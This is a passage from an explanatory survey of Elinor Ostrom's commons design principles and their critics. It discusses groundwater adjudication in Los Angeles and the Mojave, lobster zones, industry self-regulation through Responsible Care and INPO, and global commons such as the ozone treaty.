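In *Reinventing Institutions* (2002), Cleaver used this argument against what she called the school of "institutional crafting", which held that people could design suitable mechanisms for managing resources. Ostrom's account allows for some bricolage. For example, the fishers of Alanya arrived at their lottery by trial and error. Bricolage could explain how an institution came about, while the principles describe what lasting institutions have in common.

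The two sides disagree more seriously about whether an institution's form predicts how well it will work. Cleaver and de Koning wrote that there is no simple relationship between institutional form and outcomes. But in the coded comparisons, successes were far more likely than failures to have accountable monitors. Selective publication or missing information could account for some of that gap, but a critic who thinks form predicts little has to explain it.

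Bricolage is also hard to test, because almost any institution looks like a patchwork once someone has studied its history. Cleaver and de Koning acknowledged a related difficulty, citing Komakech, who tried to map all the institutional arrangements in a river basin and found the task too complex to be workable. He followed the water instead, and studied the arrangements he met on the way.

### Herders and boundaries

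Of the eight principles, clear boundaries drew the most criticism in the literature that Cox and colleagues reviewed. Some came from researchers who worked with herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Matthew Turner wrote that development workers expected a fixed community with a fixed territory, but that the herders' rules of access were "often politically malleable" and their boundaries fluid. Maryam Niamir-Fuller described groups with overlapping lands, who managed some zones jointly and negotiated access to others as needed.

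An invented example shows why herders might not want fixed boundaries. Two groups have 100 cattle each. Each year the rain favours one group's land or the other's, and the favoured land can feed 150 animals while the other can feed only 50. If both groups stay at home, one has 50 animals it can't feed and the other has spare grass for 50. If they let each other in, all 200 cattle eat. With a fixed boundary, each group could be sure of feeding its herd every year only by cutting it to 50, which would leave 100 cattle on land that can feed 200. Ostrom had made the same point about dividing a meadow with a fence, but she was arguing against private property.

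Critics who challenged principle 1 with evidence from herders did not want open access. A herding group that lets others in this year expects to be let in when its own land is dry, so it needs to know whom it is dealing with. This suggests that the principle could be revised to define which people are entitled to ask for access, without requiring boundaries around the land. The coded cases are consistent with this, since a clearly defined group of users was much more closely associated with success than clear resource boundaries were.

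But only 6 of the 91 studies in the review dealt solely with pasture, so the figures are weak evidence about herders. The repair also fails if herders can renegotiate who has a claim. Cox and colleagues described the objections to principle 1 as mainly theoretical. Their revised list still includes clear boundaries around both the users and the resource, so it does not answer the Sahelian criticism.

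### Who decides and who goes without

A village can meet principle 3 on paper by electing a committee. Cleaver (1999), in *Paradoxes of Participation*, warned that the bodies set up by development projects could become "empty shells" while people made the real decisions elsewhere. Sometimes the wealthy and well connected take over the decisions or the benefits, which researchers call elite capture. Officials from outside the village can do much the same. Critics of principle 3 objected that a committee might exist in form while someone else controlled it. They generally did not object to real participation, as Cox and colleagues noted.

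Cleaver described Margreet Zwarteveen and Neupane's study of irrigation in Nepal. Prominent men dominated the irrigation association, and some women chose not to join. These women got their water partly through male relatives and neighbours and partly by stealing it, which was easier because the association did not keep track of them. An association that leaves out some users may therefore control less of the water than its records suggest.

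Outsiders can also underestimate participation. Few women spoke at public meetings in the Tanzanian villages that Cleaver studied with Kaare. The men who spoke gave their own opinions, but the women chose a spokeswoman for each meeting and prompted her as she talked, so counting speakers would have missed most of the women who took part.

The most serious objection is that the rules leave some people out. In the dry months at Nkayi, some users, often committee members, tried to reserve the water for people living nearby who had helped to build the waterpoint. The project's talk of "ownership" encouraged them. The restrictions most hurt the poorest households, which had contributed neither cash nor labour.

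Such a restriction fits the principles fairly well. It gives the waterpoint a clear group of users (1A) and distributes benefits in proportion to contributions (2B), both of which were strongly associated with success in the coded cases. A household too poor to contribute would then be entitled to nothing. Some long-lived systems soften the rule. In the *acequias*, the community irrigation systems of Taos in New Mexico, members normally receive water and owe work in proportion to their land, but when water is scarce they make sure that each member has enough to survive. This protects poor members, but not people whom the group never admitted.

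Customary institutions may also reproduce local inequalities, so Cleaver did not claim that they were better than formal ones. In Nkayi, poor people were far less likely to attend the meetings where everyone was supposed to agree, and women with small children and absent husbands had no time to go.

The rich do not always want control, either. *Water Points and Water Policies* describes many richer residents of Sangwe, another part of Zimbabwe, as having no investment in the community's water sources, and questions whether the borehole committees can last. This is the problem of users who can go elsewhere, and here the users who leave might have paid for repairs.

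Some disadvantages begin well outside the village. Cleaver and de Koning compared three studies from Usangu. Lecoutere found less conflict over irrigation than she had expected, and thought that overlapping institutions helped some people settle disputes. Odgaard found that custom and state law together disadvantaged herders, poor women and fishing people. Cleaver and her colleagues found that herders could choose the institutions that suited them and adapt others, but that state policies and economic trends still restricted their way of life. Principle 7 would protect the herders' right to organise but would not give them influence over those policies.

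### Committees to order

In a 2014 article that Cleaver and de Koning summarise, Fred Saunders suggested that commons scholars may have unintentionally contributed to the disappointing results of many development projects. Participation and empowerment had proved hard to turn into workable arrangements. In *Reinventing institutions*, Cleaver (2003) objected that policymakers were putting abstract "design principles" into practice in an oversimplified way.

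Committees suit donors because they are visible and a project can set them up within its budget and schedule. But they may not be needed. In one Tanzanian village, a project planned new water user groups although savings clubs, women's clubs and the local administration were already managing the water. Cleaver also cited reports that such bodies collapsed once the funding stopped. Whaley, Cleaver and Mwathunga (2020) reported Booth's stronger claim that requiring people to form committees inhibits better ways of working.

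Ostrom agreed with much of this. She had warned planners against blueprints, and in *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (2007) she criticised the search for a single solution to every resource problem. Cox and colleagues pointed out that imposing the same institution everywhere would violate principle 2A, that rules should fit local conditions. It is also unclear how much her list is to blame. Nkayi's committees probably owed more to ordinary ideas of good administration, since elections and minutes are not among the eight principles and Cleaver began her fieldwork only two years after Ostrom's book appeared.

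The six-country monitoring trials and the laboratory guidance on penalties also suggest that outsiders can usefully introduce parts of an institution, although the programme in Namibia did not improve the pasture. Ostrom's warning does not solve the practical problem, because an official with a hundred villages and a two-year budget still has to decide what to do in each.

Whaley and colleagues discussed the alternative of "working with the grain", which means finding out how people already manage things and supporting that. Supporting existing arrangements risks helping the people who are already in charge. Cleaver recommended making local bodies more inclusive while supporting them, but a headman who benefits from the present arrangement may want only the support.

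### Whose success?

A shellfish cooperative in Connemara, in the west of Ireland, set out to rebuild the native oyster stock and failed, so two of the large coded comparisons counted it as a failure. But Nathalie Steins and Victoria Edwards, who wrote the original study, had found that the cooperative also had a hidden aim, to keep fish farming from expanding into important fishing grounds, and it achieved that. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020) used the case in *Defining Success in the Commons* to show how much a single yes-or-no judgement can hide.

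One review covered 45 studies that each compared more than 20 cases. Together, the studies measured seven kinds of success, but most used only one, usually something like productivity or biodiversity. Most did not discuss power or say who was supposed to benefit. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In Mawlyngbna, India, a community kept its forest and institutions in good order, but the arrangement involved inequality among the villagers. The case would count as an unqualified success if only the forest's condition were measured.

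This weakens one of the main replies to the critics. Cox and colleagues concluded that the sharpest criticisms of the principles were abstract rather than empirical, based partly on the low average score of just nine theoretical studies. More importantly, they defined success in the coded cases as long-term environmental management, so evidence that a well-kept forest had been closed to poor women could not count against any principle. Cleaver's objections also came from five years of fieldwork, even if she expressed many of them as theory.

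Researchers can measure fairness alongside the condition of the resource, and some early results favor Ostrom. Lauren Persha and colleagues measured both the livelihoods people drew from forests and the number of tree species. Forests were more likely to do well on both measures where users had helped make the rules. This supports principle 3 on a broader test, although a forest can provide good livelihoods on average while some households get very little.

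### More conditions than cases

Critics also found the list too short and wanted it to cover trust between users, the nature of the resource and the influence of outside markets, among other things. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles were incomplete. In 2001 Arun Agrawal combined the conditions proposed in Ostrom's book and other leading studies, and counted more than thirty.

Researchers cannot separate the effects of that many conditions using any existing set of cases. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or just over a billion. Even if researchers considered only interactions between two conditions, they would have 435 pairs to examine. Baggio and colleagues had complete information on 11 principles for only 27 cases.

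It is also risky to ignore how the principles interact with local conditions. Agrawal complained that they describe general features of successful institutions but don't specify when each one matters. A guard may be essential where timber sells for a high price and a waste of money where it does not. If so, recommending guards everywhere will be wrong in some places, and their average effect across both kinds of place won't match their effect in either.

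Ostrom responded with the SES framework, a long checklist for diagnosing what kind of problem a group faces. It covered many of the missing factors, but in *The Commons* (2023), Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan observed that giving up a short list had made it harder to accumulate knowledge across studies. Researchers now choose different variables and define them differently, so their results are hard to compare. Agrawal and colleagues recommended consistent measurements and more careful tests of cause and effect rather than more variables.

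## Self-governance with the state behind it: water basins, fisheries and industries

Principle 7 requires only that a government not challenge users' authority to make their own rules. The groundwater pumpers of Los Angeles County, whom Ostrom studied for her doctorate in the 1960s, needed much more from government. No central regulator told them how much to pump, but they used the courts, a state agency and new taxing districts to bind themselves.

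### How West Basin's pumpers bound themselves

West Basin lies beneath the coast of Los Angeles County. By the 1940s cities, oil companies and private water companies were pumping out far more fresh water than flowed in, and seawater was taking its place. Blomquist (1992) explained in *Dividing the Waters* that every user gained in the short run by continuing to pump. The law made matters worse because, until 1951, users who switched to imported water risked losing their right to the groundwater. Courts were also starting to base rights on past pumping, so users in neighbouring basins pumped as much as they could use.

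In 1946 twenty of the users formed an association. Members paid dues in proportion to the pumping they reported, and their votes depended on the same figure. Because under-reporting cost members votes and over-reporting raised their dues, the association got fairly accurate figures without inspecting anyone's wells.

The pumpers had a model nearby in Raymond Basin, where the city of Pasadena had taken the other pumpers to court. The judgment gave all pumping rights equal priority and cut them until the total matched the safe yield, the amount a basin can supply every year without running down. According to the Arroyo Seco Foundation's *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication*, the judge signed an agreement that the parties had worked out themselves. The state water department became watermaster, the official who polices the agreement. Judges could be this flexible because their power in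 water cases extended to "working out a fair and just solution", according to a 1938 ruling quoted by Blomquist (2016).

Three West Basin pumpers sued 151 others in October 1945, and the judge later added 340 more. He asked the state's engineers to study the basin. In a 1952 draft report, they found that users were taking 90,000 acre-feet a year, while only about 24,400 flowed in. An acre-foot supplies a household of five for about a year. The engineers recommended cutting pumping by two-thirds, to 30,000 acre-feet a year.

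This alarmed the large pumpers, who negotiated a milder cut of 25 per cent through their association. Nobody who signed had to cut back until users with 70 per cent of the rights had signed, so conditional cooperators could commit themselves without fear of being the only ones. Fifty users with more than 80 per cent of the rights signed, and in 1955 the judge ordered them to keep their agreement.

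An invented example shows what the court contributed. A company pumps 900 acre-feet a year. The negotiated agreement would leave it 675, and the engineers' plan would leave it 300. If the company refuses to sign and there is a probability *p* that the judge imposes the engineers' plan, it can expect

300*p* + 900(1 − *p*) = 900 − 600*p*.

Signing is better when this is less than 675, which happens when *p* is above 0.375. Without a court, *p* is zero, so a company that counts only this year's water never signs. The threat doesn't have to be certain, but it has to be believable, and the threatened outcome has to be worse than the agreement.

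The city of Hawthorne refused to sign either this agreement or the final settlement of 1961, and then appealed. It lost in 1964, nineteen years after the case began. Water levels had meanwhile fallen under Hawthorne and risen elsewhere, leaving the city with the highest pumping costs in the basin.

### New districts, and what they cost

The 1961 settlement gave 99 parties rights to about 64,000 acre-feet a year, roughly twice what the basin could safely supply. The pumpers therefore had to find more water, but they couldn't do it alone because users upstream in Central Basin were taking water that would otherwise have flowed to them. The two groups had already persuaded the state legislature to allow a new kind of district that could tax pumping. They collected more than 100,000 signatures to create one, and residents approved it four to one in 1959.

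The district buys water, and the county spreads it on the ground upstream so that it sinks into both basins. The county also injects fresh water through wells along the coast to hold back seawater. In this polycentric system, the associations negotiate, the court makes their agreements binding, the watermaster reports on each party's pumping, and the district raises money.

Compliance was remarkably good. *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (Blomquist 1992) reported that nobody had penalised any user in the seven managed basins it studied, although one had been managed for almost fifty years. At Castellón, by contrast, farmers paid more than 400 fines a year. The Californian pumpers were mostly large organisations, and everyone could see in the watermaster's reports how much each had taken. The public helped to pay for this monitoring.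 In West Basin, the parties covered only half the watermaster's costs in most years.

The arrangement was expensive to create. The West Basin litigation cost about $3 million, and the seawater that entered the basin during the lengthy case still filled about a fifth of its usable storage around 1990. Blomquist nevertheless considered preservation a bargain. He estimated that an acre-foot of water in West Basin cost an average of $236 in 1985, and would have cost $739 if users had destroyed the basin and had to replace it. Nearly all the difference is the cost of building reservoirs, since imported water alone cost only $240. He used the lowest available estimates for the reservoirs, but the saving still depends on how much storage the region would have needed.

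West Basin's users could also cut their pumping more easily than a village with no other source of water, because they could buy water from the Colorado River. Groundwater eventually supplied only about 15 per cent of what they used. Pumping less meant paying more for water, whereas a farmer in Valencia who missed his turn to irrigate could lose a crop.

Not everyone benefited. In 1950, 232 small pumpers together took only 5 per cent of West Basin's groundwater. Many small users stopped pumping, partly because defending their rights in court would have cost too much and partly because the city was spreading. By 1990 only 32 parties were still pumping. California WaterBlog's *The hard work of sustainable groundwater management* (2015) pointed out that the Los Angeles settlements also set aside no water for fish or other environmental uses.

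### Why the same method failed on the Mojave

Water users along the Mojave River, in the desert to the northeast, had the same state laws and courts and hired some of the same lawyers and experts. Pumping was also concentrated, with 28 users accounting for about 74 per cent of the reported total. Yet their first attempt to settle their water rights collapsed after ten years.

Water users along the Mojave River had never agreed that there was a problem. In 1964 the new Mojave Water Agency called the area's serious overdraft an "unquestionable fact". The same year, the state water department found no sign of overdraft in any of the three basins along the river. Users also disagreed about whether the water was an underground stream or a series of basins, which affected their legal rights. West Basin users had spent years gathering information before they settled, but the Mojave agency sued in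 1966 while the parties still disagreed about the facts.

The agency covered an area almost the size of Connecticut, with at least a dozen groundwater basins. Users in each basin feared paying for water that would go to the others. The agency's staff invited the large pumpers to meetings by letter and relied on newspaper notices to reach everyone else. Small pumpers downstream concluded that the big users upstream were dividing up the river without them.

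As in West Basin, the agreement would take effect only when enough users had signed, in this case users together holding 150,000 acre-feet of rights. As its supporters neared that total, they needed the remaining signatures more, so the holdouts could demand more. The supporters offered generous rights in exchange for signatures until they were promising far more water than the river system supplied. That supply was 75,000 acre-feet a year, or perhaps 100,000 counting water that returned to the ground after use. The agency had a claim to imported water but no way to pay for regular deliveries.

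Floods in 1969 raised the water level in some wells by up to 40 feet, which made the matter seem less urgent. Opponents then won seats on the agency's board, and in December 1974 it voted six to five to drop its own lawsuit. The judge dismissed the case in 1976.

The overdraft grew, and in 1990 the downstream city of Barstow sued users upstream. The agency soon asked the court to limit pumping. The Water Education Foundation dates the eventual Mojave settlement to 1996. The first attempt had failed on several of Ostrom's principles, mainly clear boundaries (principle 1), rules that fit local conditions (2) and a say for the people affected (3). A court could enforce an agreement but couldn't supply the trust and shared understanding that users needed to reach one.

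Many other groundwater users in California never organised. In 2014 the state passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, which requires local agencies to bring their basins into balance under state supervision. *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (Maven's Notebook, 2017) put the number of basins that had to comply at 127. Some had been in overdraft for decades, even though their users had the same right to sue and negotiate that West Basin's pumpers had used.

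### Maine's lobster zones

Maine's lobster fishers had an informal system long before the state made part of it official. The anthropologist James Acheson, who studied them for decades, described "harbor gangs", groups of fishers that each defended the waters near their harbour. A gang might first warn an intruder by tying a knot around his buoy, then cut his traps loose if he came back. The penalties were graduated, but cutting traps was illegal, and the gangs had no lawful way to limit how many traps their own members set.

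A 1995 state law divided the coast into seven zones, each with a council elected by its licensed fishers. A council can propose limits on the number of traps and on fishing hours. If two-thirds of those voting agree, the state can make the proposal a binding regulation, which its wardens enforce. This is a clear case of nesting (principle 8), since the state keeps control of coast-wide rules such as the ban on taking egg-bearing females.

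The zones made collective choice easier, but their effect on the lobsters is hard to judge. Acheson found that when fishers adopted trap limits, many who had been using fewer traps set more, up to the new maximum. Catches rose enormously, but the rise began before the law and was probably helped by warmer water and the loss of cod, which eat young lobsters.

### What a state can add

These cases suggest that a government can help a self-governing group in four ways. It can supply legal authority, since the West Basin association could not tax anyone or bind a city that stayed out, but the district and the court could. It can also supply information, as the state's engineers did. It can stand ready to punish users who ignore their neighbours. And it can defend the group against outsiders, which Mexico's government failed to do for the divers of Puerto Peñasco when boats from elsewhere entered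 their fishing reserves.

Ostrom wrote in 2000 that larger regimes can help local groups by providing accurate information, places to settle conflicts and support for local enforcement. Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, found that the state performed similar functions in Ostrom's own cases, including providing an arena where users can reach enforceable agreements without much time or expense. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiators as working in the "shadow of hierarchy" when they know that a government could impose a decision if they fail to agree.

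Users can provide some of this help themselves. West Basin's pumpers collected a good deal of information, and the Alanya fishers did their own monitoring. But compelling a determined holdout is much harder without public authority. Mansbridge pointed out that there is no state at the international level, and argued that problems such as global warming require institutions to perform the same functions there.

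### When an outside rule does harm

Government help can also weaken cooperation. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran an experiment with villagers in three rural areas of Colombia. Each villager, in a group of eight, decided how much time to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest. Villagers earned more by collecting more, but this caused erosion that spoiled everyone's water.

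After several rounds without rules, some groups could talk before each decision. Others faced an outside rule that set the best limit for the group, with a fine for anyone an inspector caught exceeding it. Each player had only a one in sixteen chance of inspection in any round, to resemble weak enforcement in a real forest.

The groups that could talk did better than those under the rule, even though the rule specified exactly what to do. Players under the rule held back at first, but soon behaved more selfishly than before. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out players' concern for the group. Players may have started thinking about whether they would get caught instead of what they owed their neighbours.

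The experiment shows that a government can make things worse by replacing an agreement with a rule it barely enforces. It doesn't show that a weak rule would harm a group that could also discuss it, because no group had both a rule and the chance to talk. In West Basin, the court enforced terms that the pumpers had negotiated themselves, and the watermaster recorded everyone's pumping, whereas the experiment checked only one user in sixteen.

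### When firms share a reputation

Public trust can be a resource that companies in the same industry share but none of them owns. People who can't tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one judge the whole industry together. No firm can keep the others from benefiting from the industry's good name, and a disaster at one leaves less trust for the rest. Like Hardin's herdsman, a firm that cuts corners keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons" problem in 2002.

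In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's main American trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to sign up, but members reported on their own progress. The programme began without outside checks or explicit penalties, as did many of AI firms' safety promises decades later.

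King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of chemical firms that had joined the industry's Responsible Care programme with those of firms that had not. Members were not improving faster, and by some measures they were improving more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. They may have had the most to gain from a better reputation, whether or not they changed their behaviour.

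Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a less favourable result. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Firms chose whether to join, and statistical adjustment can't entirely remove the differences between members and non-members. They also found in a companion study that members had fewer accidents, so the programme may have worked better where a failure would be sudden and visible, and would hurt the firm responsible. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so these results describe only the programme's earlier form.

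### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities faced a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose history Joseph Rees told in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

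INPO sent teams to inspect each plant, including experienced staff from other utilities. They watched people work, reported what they found and rated the plant. INPO kept the ratings from the public but showed them to the heads of the utilities at their meetings, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face his peers. The utilities' mutual insurer also took the ratings into account, so a poor rating cost a utility money.

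INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that could fine a utility or shut its reactor. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and its top executives soon left.

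Safety at American nuclear plants improved considerably in the years after Three Mile Island. INPO was probably partly responsible, but federal rules also became stricter and operators gained experience. INPO kept its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders could not easily check its work.

INPO met most of Ostrom's principles. Its membership was clearly defined and included every utility running a commercial reactor (principle 1), and the industry helped set its own standards (3). Its inspectors knew the work, and many came from other member utilities (4). Pressure on a utility rose from a private report to embarrassment before peers, higher insurance costs and an appeal to the company's board (5). The regulator accepted INPO's role while keeping its own powers (7), and INPO's position between the individual plants and the federal agency resembled nesting (8). Local fit (2) and conflict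 resolution (6) are less clear, since the standards were national and INPO handled most disagreements in private.

Responsible Care also had a clear membership and rules its members had helped write, but in its early years it lacked independent monitoring and a credible series of penalties. Government regulators could punish a chemical firm for breaking the law, but they did not back the programme's own codes as firmly as the nuclear commission backed INPO.

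The two industries also differed in how much their members competed. In INPO's first years, most nuclear utilities were monopolies in their own territories, with prices set by state regulators. A utility that helped another run its reactor safely was unlikely to lose customers by doing so, and it could often pass the cost of its own precautions on to its customers. Chemical companies sold competing products, so spending on safety could put a firm at a disadvantage, and sharing safety knowledge could help a rival. INPO survived when some states opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s, but by then it had been inspecting plants for more than a decade, so it did not have to create that system among firms competing for the same customers.

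## What changes between a village and the globe

American nuclear operators policed one another knowing that a federal commission could shut down their reactors. No body has comparable power over the governments that share the oceans, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space, which Ostrom called global common spaces in a talk in 2000. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s over how much of what she learned in villages applies to these spaces.

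### Six obstacles

In 1999 Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why global commons would be especially hard to govern. One was the number of users, then 6 billion. Another was that cultural differences make it harder to find shared interests, particularly between rich and poor countries. A third was that global resources affect one another in complicated ways. For example, many of the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying gases in refrigerators are powerful greenhouse gases. A fourth was that the world now changes so fast that past experience is a poorer guide.

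The other two obstacles are probably more serious, because they remove the means villages used to reach good rules. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Holdouts on the Mojave did the same. In West Basin, a judge could overrule the city of Hawthorne, but no court can make a state join a treaty.

The last obstacle is that we have only one globe to experiment on. The fishers of Alanya spent more than a decade trying out rules, and people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere. Suppose any set of untested rules has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If ten villages choose their rules independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A single set of rules for the whole world would still have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and nobody could copy a neighbour who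 did better.

Ostrom and colleagues concluded that these obstacles make it harder to build on local successes with confidence, but that the successes still offer starting points. They thought widely believed data could help create trust.

### Villagers and states

Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1992) that many local and global problems are alike in substance, and that users face the same underlying choice at both levels. They added that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. For example, if a forest treaty led governments to take over village forests, the villagers who had been guarding them might stop.

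*Local commons and global interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1995) compares states with villagers. States cannot ask a higher authority to enforce their promises to one another. Some villagers can't either, because the officials who might enforce an agreement are far away. There are also fewer than 200 states, and their representatives meet year after year, so a government that breaks its word will soon have to bargain with the same partners again. But the comparison fits only some villages. In others, such as Alanya, the mayor and police accepted the local rules.

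The biologist David Sloan Wilson, writing with Ostrom and Michael Cox, made the much broader claim in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013) that the principles suit groups of almost any kind, because members of any group can be tempted to benefit from the others' work without doing their share. They based this on evolutionary theory. Selfish individuals tend to do better than cooperative ones within a group, but groups of cooperators tend to do better than selfish groups. Rules that stop members from profiting at one another's expense therefore help the whole group.

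Wilson used the principles to design a programme for struggling high-school students in Binghamton, New York. The students, chosen at random from those eligible, did much better than a comparison group. But the programme also changed the teaching and the surroundings, so the results can't show how much the principles contributed.

The evolutionary argument is weakest at the global level. It depends on many groups competing and those with poor rules losing out, but humanity as a whole has no rival. Following the principles also doesn't make a group's aims good. Companies that fix prices, for example, need to know who is in the cartel, watch one another and punish cheats.

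Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental treaties, doubted that states resemble villagers closely enough for Ostrom's principles to carry over. The fishers who agree to the rota at Alanya are the ones who keep or break it, but governments seldom use a shared resource themselves. Companies, farmers and households burn the fuel and catch the fish, so a government that signs a treaty must make them comply at home.

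This complicates several of the principles. The people who must obey the rules may have had no part in making them (principle 3). Other countries may be unable to tell whether a government is failing to control its companies or secretly protecting them, which makes it hard to choose a fair penalty (principle 5). But governments have police and courts, which most village associations lack, so a capable government that wants to comply can compel firms that never agreed to the rules. Young's objection therefore matters most where governments are weak or side with the industry they are supposed to restrain.

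### Stern's revised principles

In *Design principles for global commons* (2011), Paul Stern, a psychologist at the US National Research Council, examined each principle to see whether it would still apply at a global scale. According to Stern, people in a village use the resource on purpose and suffer together if they ruin it. Global damage is mostly a by-product of other activities, such as driving to work, and much of it falls on people in other countries or later generations.

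| Ostrom's principle | What Stern did with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Dropped it as meaningless for a global resource |
| 2. Rules that fit | Thought it might apply, but found it hard to say which of the planet's conditions matter |
| 3. Collective choice | Reworded it to require meaningful participation by the range of interested and affected parties |
| 4. Monitoring | Reworded it to require independent monitors who answer to those parties |
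| 5 and 6. Graduated sanctions, conflict resolution | Kept both, though the parties may live under different laws or in different centuries |
| 7 and 8. Right to organise, nested enterprises | Combined them: higher authorities should delegate power and supply knowledge and other resources |
| Additions | Invest in science; combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation; plan for institutions to change; use several types of institution |

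Stern's example for principle 2 was carbon dioxide, which affects the climate for at least a thousand years. A country could meet a single-year emissions target after decades of heavy pollution, so a budget for its total emissions over 40 years fits the problem better.

Stern's change to monitoring is the most important. Ostrom's monitors answer to the users. When the users are large polluters, they know the most about their own emissions but have a reason to under-report them, and other people bear most of the harm. Stern therefore wanted monitors to be independent of the users. He also thought local freedom to make rules could do damage where a town or company can pass its costs on to outsiders. He was extending the principles to one-way pollution, which Ostrom had left out of her study.

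The additions built on *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003). A farmer can see that a canal is dry, but users of a global commons depend on scientists to tell them about changes they can't see, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. They may not trust the scientists, and some will prefer whichever estimate lets them carry on as before. Stern therefore wanted the people affected to help decide what to study and how to use the results.

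Stern also offered the revised list for managing the risks of emerging technologies, where people share a hazard rather than a resource. A company can profit from a new technology while people who never bought it bear part of the danger. Stern hoped that institutions outside government could help manage these risks, for instance by publicising which companies behave well. The early record of Responsible Care suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough without outside checks.

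Stern's list also has less evidence behind it than Ostrom's, since, as he acknowledged, global commons provide few successes to learn from.

### Five large systems

Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, checked the original principles against five large cases. The table shows the main ones.

| | Indonesian forests | River Rhine | Great Barrier Reef | Ozone treaty | Atlantic bluefin tuna |
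|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users (1A) | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules fit conditions (2A) | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fair division of costs and benefits (2B) | No | Yes | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes, no clear effect |
| Users help make the rules (3) | More after 1998 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monitoring (4) | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Graduated sanctions (5) | Weak or absent | For factories, not farms | Yes | Never applied | Weak or absent |
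| Nested layers (8) | More after 1998 | Yes | Few | Yes, no clear effect | Yes, no clear effect |
| Result | Continued decline | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Continued decline |

The three systems that improved all had good monitoring of the resource, and the two that declined did not. In the Rhine case, large firms reported what they discharged and faced penalties, and their pollution fell. Nobody monitored farmers in the same way, and runoff from their fields remained a problem. But runoff is much harder to trace than waste from a pipe, so better rules may explain only part of the difference.

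In the coded village cases, having monitors who answered to users was closely associated with success. Fleischman and colleagues found no clear support for this in any of the five large systems. Government agencies did most of the monitoring, and the researchers thought that voters and campaign groups might have held the agencies accountable in place of users. This fits Stern's view that monitors should answer to a wider public.

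Giving users a say in decisions also mattered less than expected. On the Great Barrier Reef, the Australian authorities consulted fishers but made the decision themselves. In 2004 they increased the area closed to fishing from 4 to 34 per cent of the marine park, and the government paid over A$250 million in compensation. Stocks of the fish targeted by fishers grew, though coral continued to decline because of climate change and pollution from the land.

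Ostrom had expected people who depend heavily on a resource to take better care of it. In four of the five cases, dependence encouraged overuse, often because an industry with a lot to lose lobbied against limits. A village that ruins the forest it depends on suffers the damage itself, whereas a large industry may be able to win higher limits that harm everyone else.

The study's conclusion overstates the evidence on two of the principles. It reports strong support for graduated sanctions and conflict resolution, but the detailed results show no clear evidence that graduated sanctions affected any outcome, and no evidence directly supporting conflict resolution. The researchers chose the cases partly because they already knew them, and presented their findings as ideas for further research. As in the village cases, monitoring and success may also each contribute to the other.

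### How the ozone treaty worked

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, could destroy it. Governments agreed on a legal framework in Vienna in 1985 and on limits in Montreal in 1987. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, but the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that it initially included few developing countries. Every country has since joined.

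Efforts to protect the ozone layer have had very good results. In *Governing the invisible commons*, Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014) expected ozone to return to its normal range towards the end of the century. A United Nations-backed assessment in January 2023 was more optimistic, projecting a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Several features of the treaty dealt with problems that Ostrom and colleagues described. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so early members knew they would not be acting alone. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases already covered, with further conditions to protect both rich and poor countries. The new limits bind every member. In practice members have tried to reach consensus, but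 a single government can't block such a change indefinitely.

The treaty restricts members' trade in CFCs, and in some products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. Suppose a country would save 30 by staying out and continuing to use CFCs. If the whole market were inside the treaty, staying out would cost it 50 in lost trade. If only a share *s* of the market is inside, it loses 50*s*, so joining pays when

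50*s* > 30,

that is, when *s* is above 0.6. The measure has little effect while the treaty is small, but each large country that joins gives the rest more reason to follow. Fleischman and colleagues noted that the treaty's trade sanctions had never been used, though the threat may still have influenced governments' decisions.

Nobody can keep a country from benefiting from the ozone layer, but members of the Montreal Protocol could shut non-members out of part of their market. This restriction is a boundary in Ostrom's sense, although Stern thought boundaries had no meaning for global commons.

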